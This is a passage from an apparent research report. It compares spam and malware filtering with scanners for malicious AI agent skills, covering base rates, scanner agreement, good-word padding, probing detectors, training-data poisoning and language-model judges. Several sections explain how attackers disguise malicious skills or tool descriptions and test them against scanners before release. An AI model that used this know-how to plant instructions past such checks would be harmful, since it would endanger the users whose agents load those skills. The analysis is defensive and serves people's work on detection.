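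Better recall would hardly improve precision. A scanner that caught all 100 malicious skills with the same false-positive rate would have a precision of only 6%. For half its flags to be correct at 90% recall, the scanner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,500, which SpamAssassin's developers aimed for, precision would be 88%.

Combining scanners can also reduce false alarms. The next table assumes that each scanner has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and that the scanners' errors are independent, meaning that one scanner's mistake on a skill doesn't make another's more likely.

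| Rule for flagging a skill | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner flags it | 90 | 1,495 | 6% |
| Either of two scanners flags it | 99 | 2,915 | 3% |
| Both of two scanners flag it | 81 | 75 | 52% |
| All three of three scanners flag it | 73 | 4 | 95% |

Agreement among scanners like these would be strong evidence. Three studies from 2026 show how often real skill scanners agree.

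### How often skill scanners agree

Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on a snapshot of ClawHub they took on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, which looks mainly for known malware in a skill's files, flagged 7.75% of the 67,453 skills. A static analyzer, which matches patterns in code and text, flagged 6.57%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for, flagged 48.71%.

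All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. None of them flagged 47.22% of skills, so all three agreed on about 48% overall. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had exactly one. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair of scanners.

The overlap between scanners was low partly because SkillSpector flagged so many skills. No two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags, but SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as the static analyzer, so those two could have shared at most 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyzer flagged, compared with 49% of skills overall. The two agreed more than the low overlap suggests, but SkillSpector's agreement adds little evidence because it flagged nearly half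 of all skills.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub three weeks later, using a language-model scanner, a static analyzer and VirusTotal. All three gave usable results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, and all three flagged 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 of them.

They also checked the scanners against human judgment. They sampled 180 of the 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy. Two people with experience in software security labeled the sample without seeing the scanners' results, discussed their disagreements, and decided that 69 skills deserved a flag. The table gives each scanner's results, weighted to represent all 276 skills.

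| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static analyzer | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

Reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that called for human review, whether or not it seemed malicious. By that standard, about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag, which is why these precision figures are much higher than the 6% in the base-rate example. The reviewers would have flagged 24.2% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

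*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. It compares five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and 33 by all five. Flag rates also varied between studies. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had results for in this study, compared with 8% in the May snapshot.

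The researchers then asked whether a flagged skill still looked suspicious alongside the project it came from. A skill that handles passwords, for example, is less surprising in a password manager's repository. They sampled 2,887 pairings of a skill with a GitHub repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high risk. They used a language model to assess whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious, based on parts of the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files.

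Only 15 of the 2,887 pairings (0.52%) remained suspicious. That rate applies only to the flagged sample, which excluded ClawHub, and is not an estimate of how many of the 238,180 skills are malicious. Two researchers checked the method by examining 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. But if 15% of such repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the check was too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.52%. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

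The extra analysis cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly. It would help less with bare tool descriptions, since the scanner may have no repository to compare them with.

### Disagreement among antivirus engines

Antivirus engines disagree too, even though they all classify files as malicious or benign. Zhu and colleagues recorded daily labels from 65 engines for 14,423 Windows program files, for over a year from the day VirusTotal first received each file. The engines changed their labels more than 2.5 million times and soon reversed more than half of those changes.

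Researchers who use VirusTotal often call a file malicious if a minimum number of engines flag it. Zhu and colleagues found that 41.6% of the files switched between malicious and benign at least once during the study when the minimum was one engine, but only 3.1% did when it was two. Requiring a second engine made the labels much more stable, though a stable label can still be wrong.

The accuracy test used harmless programs and 120 scrambled samples of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. A file was classed as malicious if a minimum number of antivirus engines flagged it. When the harmless programs were not scrambled, a minimum of 2 to 15 engines worked well. When they were scrambled too, the minimum had to be at least 45 engines for 95% of the flags to be correct, and at that level the vote caught only about half of the ransomware.

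The votes were also less independent than they looked. Six engines, including those of BitDefender and GData, gave almost identical labels to nearly all the files, so six flags from that group might provide little more evidence than one. Skill scanners could have the same problem if several rely on similar language models. Their low agreement so far means that they don't simply copy one another, but their flags could still be wrong.

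### Different risks or different errors

Koc and colleagues attribute the scanners' low agreement to their different purposes. Their best evidence comes from ClawHub's final verdicts. Of the skills that ClawHub labeled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Of those labeled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. This makes sense if VirusTotal finds malware in files while SkillSpector finds skills with broad powers or poor documentation.

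But the final verdicts are not an independent standard, because ClawHub's review uses a language model that receives all three scanners' results. VirusTotal's flags may therefore have helped cause the malicious verdicts they appear to predict. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, and Koc and colleagues acknowledge that its results may therefore match the reviewing model's for the wrong reasons.

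Human judgments are a better test. In Xiong and Zhang's sample, reviewers judged between a quarter and a half of each scanner's flags to be wrong, even under a broad definition of which skills deserved a flag. If the scanners just covered different risks, their combined flags should have caught most of the skills of concern, but the reviewers found many that all three had missed. Xiong and Zhang conclude that low overlap alone cannot show that scanners complement each other.

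Both explanations are partly right. The scanners look for different things, so requiring all three to agree would discard many correct flags, including most of VirusTotal's malware detections. But a registry that acts on any single flag will also act on many false alarms. SkillSpector reported possible tool poisoning in 5,084 skills, and ClawHub's review labeled 1,621 of those clean. Nobody has checked by hand which of the two was right in each case.

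### What a "suspicious" label asks of the user

ClawHub labeled 25,504 skills suspicious in the May snapshot, 37.8% of the total and 124 times as many as it labeled malicious. Koc and colleagues describe the label as advice to review a skill before trusting it. For example, a skill for controlling Roku devices received the label although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill had a legitimate purpose but also accepted commands through channels that its documentation did not properly disclose.

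A "suspicious" label leaves the decision to someone who may have less information than the registry. People can usually judge a message in a spam folder at a glance, but the main file of a typical suspicious skill has more than 5,500 characters, and a reviewer has to work out what an agent might do after reading it. Researchers can also use the labels inconsistently. Holzbauer and colleagues describe the same 46.8% of ClawHub skills as malicious in one passage and suspicious in another.

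Some evidence suggests that people ignore such warnings. Koc and colleagues cite studies in which software developers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from code-checking tools. Those studies did not look at people choosing skills, but the incentive is similar. If most suspicious skills are harmless, users who install them anyway will rarely see anything go wrong.

Installation counts from Skills.sh also suggest that users do not avoid flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installations had been flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19.3% of all skills. The difference should be larger if users avoided flagged skills. But many of the installations may have happened before the scan, and more capable skills may attract both more users and more flags. A better test would compare installations of the same skill before and after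 its label changed.

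## Learned filters and attacks on what they learn

SpamAssassin's rules depend on people noticing that spam mentions millions of dollars or opens with "Dear Friend". A learned filter finds such signs itself, in mail that someone has already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes writing rules for six months before he tried this. Searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Counting words in the sorted mail turned up signs he had missed, such as "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic term.

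### From word counts to a probability

Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had tested a filter of this kind in 1998. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, started from Bayes' theorem, which converts the frequency of certain words in spam into the probability that a message with those words is spam. For a message containing the words w₁ to wₙ,

*P*(spam | w₁…wₙ) = *P*(w₁…wₙ | spam) × *P*(spam) / *P*(w₁…wₙ)

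The vertical bar means "given", and *P*(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam. *P*(w₁…wₙ | spam) is how often spam contains this particular combination of words. The filter can't estimate this by counting, because almost every message has a combination it hasn't processed before. Sahami and colleagues therefore assumed that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. The probability of a combination is then the product of the probabilities of its words, which the filter can estimate by counting. The method is called "naive Bayes" because of this assumption.

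Dividing the formula for spam by the same formula for legitimate mail removes the denominator and gives the odds that a message is spam:

*P*(spam | w₁…wₙ) / *P*(legitimate | w₁…wₙ) = *P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Here *r* is a word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word nine times as common in spam multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 9, and one nine times as common in legitimate mail divides them by 9.

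Graham expressed each word's evidence as a probability, *p*, which is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in both kinds of mail. He counted every occurrence in legitimate mail twice, to reduce false positives. For instance, a word that occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones has frequencies of 0.05 and, after doubling, 0.005. Its *p* is 0.05 / 0.055, or about 0.91. Words that occurred in only one kind of mail got 0.99 or 0.01, and words the filter had never seen got 0.4. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities combine as

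*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ))

Suppose a message contains three words typical of spam, with spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.7695 / (0.7695 + 0.0005), or about 0.999. The spammer then adds four words typical of legitimate mail, each with a spam probability of 0.1.

| Word's probability | Effect on the odds of spam | Odds so far | Probability so far |
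|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | × 19 | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | 171 to 1 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | 1,539 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | ÷ 9 | 171 to 1 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | ÷ 9 | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | ÷ 9 | 2.1 to 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | ÷ 9 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.19 |

The sales pitch is unchanged, but the score has fallen from 0.999 to 0.19. Graham's filter treated messages scoring above 0.9 as spam, so adding three words would have been enough to get this one through.

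Words such as "dear" and "madam" tend to appear together, but a naive Bayes filter treats them as independent. It therefore counts nearly the same evidence twice, and its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the probabilities to be accurate and flagged a message as spam only when its score was above 99.9%.

They trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk with 97.1% precision. Adding set phrases and about 20 other features, such as the hour of arrival and the type of domain the sender used, raised these figures to 98.3% and 100%. In another test, on a week of one user's mail, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones, including a junk message that someone had forwarded to the user. Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 with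 no false positives, though only on his own mail.

### The fifteen most telling words

Graham's filter combined only the fifteen words in a message whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5. All seven words in the example would count, so the result would be the same, but in a longer message the limit changes what a spammer has to add.

If a spam message contained fifteen words with spam probabilities of 0.95 and the spammer added 20 words at 0.1, a filter that combined every word would let it through. Under Graham's limit, which counts only the fifteen words farthest from 0.5, the added words would have no effect because they lie 0.4 away and the original words lie 0.45 away. In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham concluded that spammers would have to remove the bad words as well as add neutral ones.

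But the limit helps a spammer who knows some words that the filter scores as extremely innocent. Each word scored 0.01 pushes a spam word off the list, so it adds evidence of innocence and removes evidence of guilt. Six such words would get the message below the cutoff, compared with ten if the filter combined every word.

Graham expected few spammers to know those words, since each user's filter would learn from that user's mail. He often wrote about the programming language Lisp and had never received spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" worked almost like a password for reaching him. One spam message that got through his filter happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris", which are two programming languages and a friend's name. He noted that words like these would have been neutral in most people's filters.

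### Good-word attacks

Spammers began padding their messages with harmless words, and researchers measured how well this good-word attack worked. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tried it on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both on samples from collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, then made thousands of copies of one very short spam message, adding different random words to each.

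SpamBayes can label a message as spam, legitimate or "unsure". With 50 common English words added to a spam message, it was unsure about 984 of 1,000 copies. With 200, it labeled every copy legitimate. Training it on the original message beforehand only slightly delayed the change. CRM114, which had similar training, made no errors on any of the copies, and the common words tended to raise its spam scores. Wittel and Wu suggest that CRM114 had learned to treat some sequences of words as bad, but they did not test this explanation.

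In a larger experiment in 2005, described in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also gives each word a weight but adjusts all the weights together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

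| Words added to the spam | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Raised the spam score | Raised the spam score |
| Common English words, best list | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam, best list | 112 | 149 |
| Best words found by testing messages on the filter | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Wittel and Wu found the opposite for SpamBayes, which large numbers of random dictionary words did fool. The difference probably comes from the training mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites Lowd and Meek's experiment as evidence that random or common words are ineffective against naive Bayes. The attack in the table's third row is less reassuring because it required no access to the filter. The attack in the last row required sending tens of thousands of test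 messages, a tactic covered in the next section.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false-positive rate. It was also easier to fool once an attacker could test messages on it, because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy under attack.

Lowd and Meek found one effective defense, frequent retraining. The attacks that used test messages had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After they added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, with the spam among them padded in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, because the padding words had become signs of spam. Lowd and Meek describe the experiment as preliminary, and it assumes that the defender gets labeled examples of the new padding before the spammer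 finds new words.

### Filtering as a game

Retraining reacts to a change after it has happened. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to calculate the change in advance by modelling the filter and the spammer as players in a game, each with possible gains and losses. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every alteration, because a diluted advertisement sells less.

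In the seven-word example, the original message has odds of 1,539 to 1, which must fall to 9 to 1, Graham's cutoff of 0.9, to pass the filter. Suppose that adding a word at 0.1 costs the spammer 1 unit in lost sales, while deleting the word at 0.95, perhaps the name of the product, costs 4. The cheapest disguise that works is adding three words, which costs 3 units. If delivery is worth 5 units, the spammer makes the change. If it is worth only 2, the spammer leaves the message as it is and the filter catches it.

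A filter that can do the same calculation can account for the disguise. It is more likely to flag a message that looks barely innocent if a spammer could have produced it from obvious spam with little effort. In experiments on spam, this filter could greatly outperform a standard naive Bayes filter.

The method assumes that both players know each other's costs, that the spammer knows everything the filter has learned, and that the spammer does not expect the filter to anticipate anything. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues gave up on finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, because there are far too many possible strategies to search. The lasting part of their work is probably the argument that a filter does not have to make evasion impossible if it can make the cheapest successful disguise cost more than the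 attack earns.

### The Cylance case

Malware detectors that learn from examples can have the same weakness. Cylance sold an antivirus product that relied mainly on a learned model instead of signatures. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that the model accepted most of the malicious files they tried when those files also contained certain harmless content. Cylance replied that the problem affected only one component of its product, and it released a fix.

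In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, a malware author loses nothing by adding the disguise, because a program can carry data that it never uses and still run exactly as before. Spammers lose more by padding their messages because the recipient may see the padding, although hiding it could reduce that loss.

### Concept drift

A learned detector can also lose accuracy over time without anyone attacking it directly, which is called concept drift. Its word frequencies describe the mail of a particular period, and mail changes as products, senders and subjects come and go. Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this drift from spammers' adaptation, since ordinary drift would happen whatever the filter did, while spammers change their messages in response to it. A method that only follows gradual change will fall behind each time spammers react to it.

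In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb examined which spam techniques had disappeared. They ran SpamAssassin's tests on spam from successive months and recorded how often each test matched. Some techniques became extinct (spammers stopped using them), while others coexisted with the filters (spammers kept using them even though the filters detected them). Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages they had collected over five years. They also formally defined both patterns and the complex trends that Pu and Webb had described.

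Spammers may keep using a technique after some filters detect it, because many recipients have weak filters or none, or because replacing it is more trouble than it is worth. This coexistence means that old rules and training examples keep some of their value for the defender, and that a drop in one technique's use doesn't show that the filter caused it.

Drift makes a detector's test results depend on how researchers divide their data. If they choose test samples at random from several years of data, the detector trains on malware from the same months as the test malware, including close relatives of it. No deployed detector has that advantage. Sahami and colleagues and Lowd and Meek tested spam filters on mail that arrived after the training mail, but malware researchers often split their samples at random.

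In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues tested Android malware detectors with about 129,000 apps from three years. They required every training app to be older than every test app, the harmless and malicious test apps to come from the same period, and the share of malware to be realistic. The second condition matters because a detector trained on old malware and new harmless apps can score well just by recognizing old apps. Under all three conditions, well-known detectors did much worse than their published results, and they got worse as the test apps got newer.

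### Poisoned training data

When a filter retrains on incoming mail, the people who send that mail can influence what it learns. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2008 that an attacker could use this influence to make a filter useless. They assumed that the attacker could send messages to the victim and that the victim would correctly label them all as spam.

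The attack messages contained many ordinary words. When SpamBayes trained on them as spam, it raised the spam scores of those words, and legitimate mail that used them began to look like spam. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from running it. A user who then switches the filter off receives all the spam. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

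In a narrower version of the attack, the attacker tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by guessing some of its words and sending spam that included them. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's label for 60% of the target messages.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defense that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it worsens the results too much. In a preliminary test, the defense caught every message from the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not recognize messages from the narrow attack, because they affected only the filtering of a message that had not yet arrived.

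### Learned detection in 2025 and 2026

Learned detectors are now standard in spam filters and antivirus products, usually alongside signatures, reputation and other evidence. Google said in September 2025 that Gmail's protections blocked more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. Nobody outside Google can check that figure, and it covers the whole system, not just the classifier that reads the text.

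Malware researchers have also changed their tests. EMBER2024, a public dataset that Robert Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, covers more than 3.2 million files and comes with a separate set of malware that antivirus products at first missed. A detector can do well on the main collection and still do badly on that set, which is closer to what an attacker would choose to send.

### Who labels the examples

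Spam filters had an unusually good supply of training data because users could label a message by clicking a button. Lowd and Meek's 500,000 messages came from volunteers who labeled them this way. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham noted that an earlier spam filter had trained on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, so few that more data should still have improved its performance.

Research on malicious agent skills would benefit from a larger collection of confirmed attacks from the wild. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public collections of skills and security records, 11 of which supplied malicious skills. Only three of the 11 consist entirely of malicious skills found in the wild, and those three supplied 360 of the 8,414 malicious samples. Some of the other collections also include wild samples, but researchers created much of their material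 by writing malicious skills or planting attacks in existing ones.

To build a test set, *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) filtered 175,891 distinct skills from two catalogues down to 4,308 candidates and kept 139 that were obviously malicious. These numbers give an idea of how much sorting it takes to find a small set of clear examples, but they don't estimate how common malicious skills are. Of those 139 skills, 131 consisted of a single instruction file with no scripts or other attachments, so a scanner would have had only text to judge.

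Harmless examples are also hard to find. Wang and colleagues found 48,217 candidate skills but accepted only 2,251, because most of the others had only weak evidence of being harmless, such as a scanner not flagging them. A detector trained on such skills would learn the earlier scanner's mistakes. An attacker could also poison it by publishing many skills that no scanner flags and waiting for them to enter the training data as harmless. After removing duplicates and 34 skills whose labels conflicted between collections, the researchers had 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

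Spam filters could also learn from each user's own mail, so a spammer could not see which words a particular person's filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Tool scanners lack this advantage. An agent's user may have only a few dozen tools, too few to learn word frequencies from, so scanner companies offer everyone the same rules or model. Lowd and Meek's filters were also shared by many users, and a word list that worked on one mailbox worked on the rest.

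### Skills from unfamiliar collections

Wang and colleagues trained three simple text filters on their collection. Like naive Bayes, the filters weigh words or fragments of words, but they set the weights by other methods. The researchers scored the filters with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for the malicious skills and another for the harmless ones, then averages the two. A perfect score is 1.

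When the researchers divided the skills at random, the filters scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Some malicious skills share a template, so a random division can put near-copies in both the training and the test data. Keeping each group of similar malicious skills together lowered the best filter's score only from 0.932 to 0.916. When the researchers kept three whole collections out of the training data and tested on those, the best score fell to 0.665.

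Most of the loss came from false alarms. The best filter still caught 802 of the 839 malicious skills in the unfamiliar collections, but it also flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% of harmless skills on the random division. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in its training collections and flagged those written in another style. Training on a more even mix lowered the false-positive rate to 43.3%, still far too high for a registry.

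*TESSERACT* found a similar bias in malware tests, though there it came from the samples' dates rather than their collections. Several collections contain only malicious skills, while another is almost entirely harmless, so a filter can score well on a random split partly by recognizing which collection a sample came from. The 62.4% false-alarm rate, however, depends heavily on the style of one collection, which supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills and 293 of the 340 false alarms. The test also holds out sources rather than later dates, so it does not measure how quickly a skill detector would become outdated.

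The researchers ran three existing scanners on the same unfamiliar skills, giving each one only the skill's main instruction file.

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned text filter | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner, local checks | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, language model switched off | 0% | 0.55% |

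SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so in this test a flagged skill was more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one. The learned filter did better, but nearly all of its flags would still be wrong in the registry from the previous section, where 100 of 30,000 skills are malicious. At the same error rates, it would flag about 96 of the malicious skills and 18,700 of the harmless ones. Roughly one flagged skill in 200 would be malicious, compared with one in 300 if skills were picked at random.

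The very low figures for Cisco and SkillSpector depend on the settings. SkillSpector normally uses a language model, and Wang and colleagues counted only Cisco's high and critical alerts. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) chose their cutoffs on a separate set of skills, then tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. It caught 91% of the malicious skills, compared with 2.5% in Wang and colleagues' study, and flagged 55% of the harmless ones (33 of 60), compared with 1.1%. A skill scanner's detection rate means little without its cutoff and false-positive rate.

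All of these results concern skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* left out the MCP items in one of its sources, and no comparable test exists for bare tool descriptions. A filter would have less text to work with in those descriptions, so it might do worse.

### When a language model is the judge

A language model has learned from a lot of text, so it might need fewer confirmed attacks to learn from than a word filter does. Truong-Le and colleagues tested this by switching on the optional language-model check in Cisco's scanner, using Qwen3:8B, a small model that anyone can run. Recall fell from 91% to 85%, and false alarms rose from 33 to 40 of the 60 harmless skills. A larger model, like those that VirusTotal and ClawHub use, might well do better. Still, the result shows that adding a language model does not always improve a scanner.

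Graham's filter worked because spam used a narrow and peculiar vocabulary. The word "describe" never appeared in his 4,000 spam messages. Poisoned tool descriptions and malicious skills have no such vocabulary, which is probably one reason both word filters and language models raise so many false alarms.

It is less clear whether a good-word attack would work on a language-model judge. The judge does not add up separate weights for each word, so a list of harmless words should not cancel out a plain instruction to steal a key. But harmless context can change its verdict. When Holzbauer and colleagues gave a model the project surrounding each high-risk skill, almost none of the skills still looked suspicious. Most of those projects may well have been legitimate, but an attacker could also write a plausible explanation.

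The padding would have a drawback for the attacker, as it did in Dalvi and colleagues' game. The agent's model also reads the whole tool description, so text that makes an instruction look harmless to the judge may make the agent less likely to follow it. Malware authors who hid data in an unused part of a file did not have this problem. Space is also limited in the part of a skill that loads at startup. The 112 words needed against naive Bayes would take up most of a 1,024-character description.

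Defenders who use a general-purpose model can't retrain it every week on the latest attacks, as they could a spam filter. They can rewrite its instructions or add examples of new attacks, but each change may make it misjudge skills it used to judge correctly, so they need to test each change on labeled skills. However, the model doesn't learn from the skills it examines, so someone who uploads thousands of misleading skills to a registry can't shift its verdicts the way Nelson and colleagues shifted those of SpamBayes, unless the scanner company later uses those skills as training data.

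## Testing an attack against the detector before release

Lowd and Meek found their most effective padding words by probing a filter, which means sending it test messages and noting which ones it blocks. The attacker learns from every verdict. If the filter blocks a message but passes it with one word removed, the attacker knows that the filter treats that word as a sign of spam.

Testing variants of an attack against a detector can help an attacker even if it reveals nothing about the detector's rules. Suppose a scanner has 95% recall, so an attacker who releases one untested variant has a 5% chance of getting past it. An attacker who tests 60 variants in private has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes, because the chance that the scanner catches all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The attacker then releases only a variant that passed, so the scanner's 95% recall doesn't protect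 the victims. This calculation assumes that the variants are independent, but real variants resemble one another, so an attacker might need more than 60.

### How many queries an attacker needs

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many tests an attacker needs to find a disguise that gets past the filter with few changes to the message. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can then submit any other message. Each test, or query, returns only "blocked" or "passed".

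The attacker also has an ideal message *b*, the advertisement that would sell best. As in Dalvi and colleagues' game, changing it has a cost:

*a*(*x*) = *a*₁|*x*₁ − *b*₁| + … + *a*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

Here *x*₁ is 1 if message *x* contains the first word on a list and 0 if it doesn't, *b*₁ is defined the same way for the ideal message, and *a*₁ is the cost of adding or removing that word. The attacker wants the lowest-cost message that the filter passes.

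The results apply to linear filters, which give each feature a fixed weight and block a message if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. Naive Bayes filters are linear because multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

Some filters use features that can take any value, such as a length or a rate. An attacker can find the boundary of such a filter by repeatedly halving the gap between a blocked message and one that passes. Changing each feature in turn until the verdict flips then reveals the features' relative weights. The best disguise changes only the feature with the most weight relative to how much changing it reduces the message's value to the attacker. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can bring the attacker's loss as close to the minimum as desired, and that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features.

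Words are harder because they are either present or absent. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know every word's effect. They can start from the message that passes and move it toward the ideal advertisement by undoing one change or replacing two changes with one, keeping each edit if the message still passes the filter.

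When no further step works, the attacker's message has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to pass. If a message could pass with fewer than half as many changes, at least one of those changes would do more than the two weakest changes in the attacker's message combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with that one. The proof assumes that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker.

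Lowd and Meek tried this on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on the Hotmail messages from their good-word study. They ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
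| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. After such a failure, a real attacker could try again with a different pair of messages. Lowd and Meek expected someone with knowledge of spam to need far fewer queries, because they had designed their method to be easy to analyze.

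Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate test mail, far more than a mail provider could tolerate, so disguising a message probably took more words than it would in practice. But the proofs assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, and that the filter never changes and always returns the same verdict for the same message. Lowd and Meek left open how well the attack would work on a noisy or frequently retrained filter.

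Some detectors are much harder to probe. If a detector passed only two messages and the attacker knew the less useful one, they might have to try every combination of words to find the other. With 30 words, that is more than a billion combinations. A list of approved items is similar, because resembling an approved item doesn't help the attacker.

### Scan4You

Malware authors can test files on ordinary antivirus products, but many of these products report suspicious files to their makers. Scan4You, a website that operated from 2009 to 2017, sold tests meant to avoid this. According to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, the site ran files through more than 35 antivirus engines and usually kept their reporting features switched off. One scan cost 15 cents, and 100,000 scans cost $30 a month. At the monthly rate, the median query counts in Lowd and Meek's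 experiment would have cost between about $3 and $78.

One Scan4You customer used the service to test malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American stores, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers, and connected its toolkit directly to Scan4You so that users could test files without visiting the website. These cases show that successful criminals used the service, but not how much less they would have stolen without it.

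Authorities arrested Scan4You's operators, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, in Latvia in 2017. An American jury convicted Bondars the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Smaller sites resold Scan4You's scans, and the British owner of one of them, Refud.me, received a two-year sentence in 2018.

Bondars appealed, arguing in part that he should have had more freedom to question an FBI agent and show a legitimate need for anonymous scanning. In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit found that he had been able to present this defense and upheld the convictions. The court called anonymity Scan4You's "key feature", but it also relied on evidence that the two men marketed the site to hackers and used it to develop their own malware. The decision therefore doesn't make private scanning a crime in itself.

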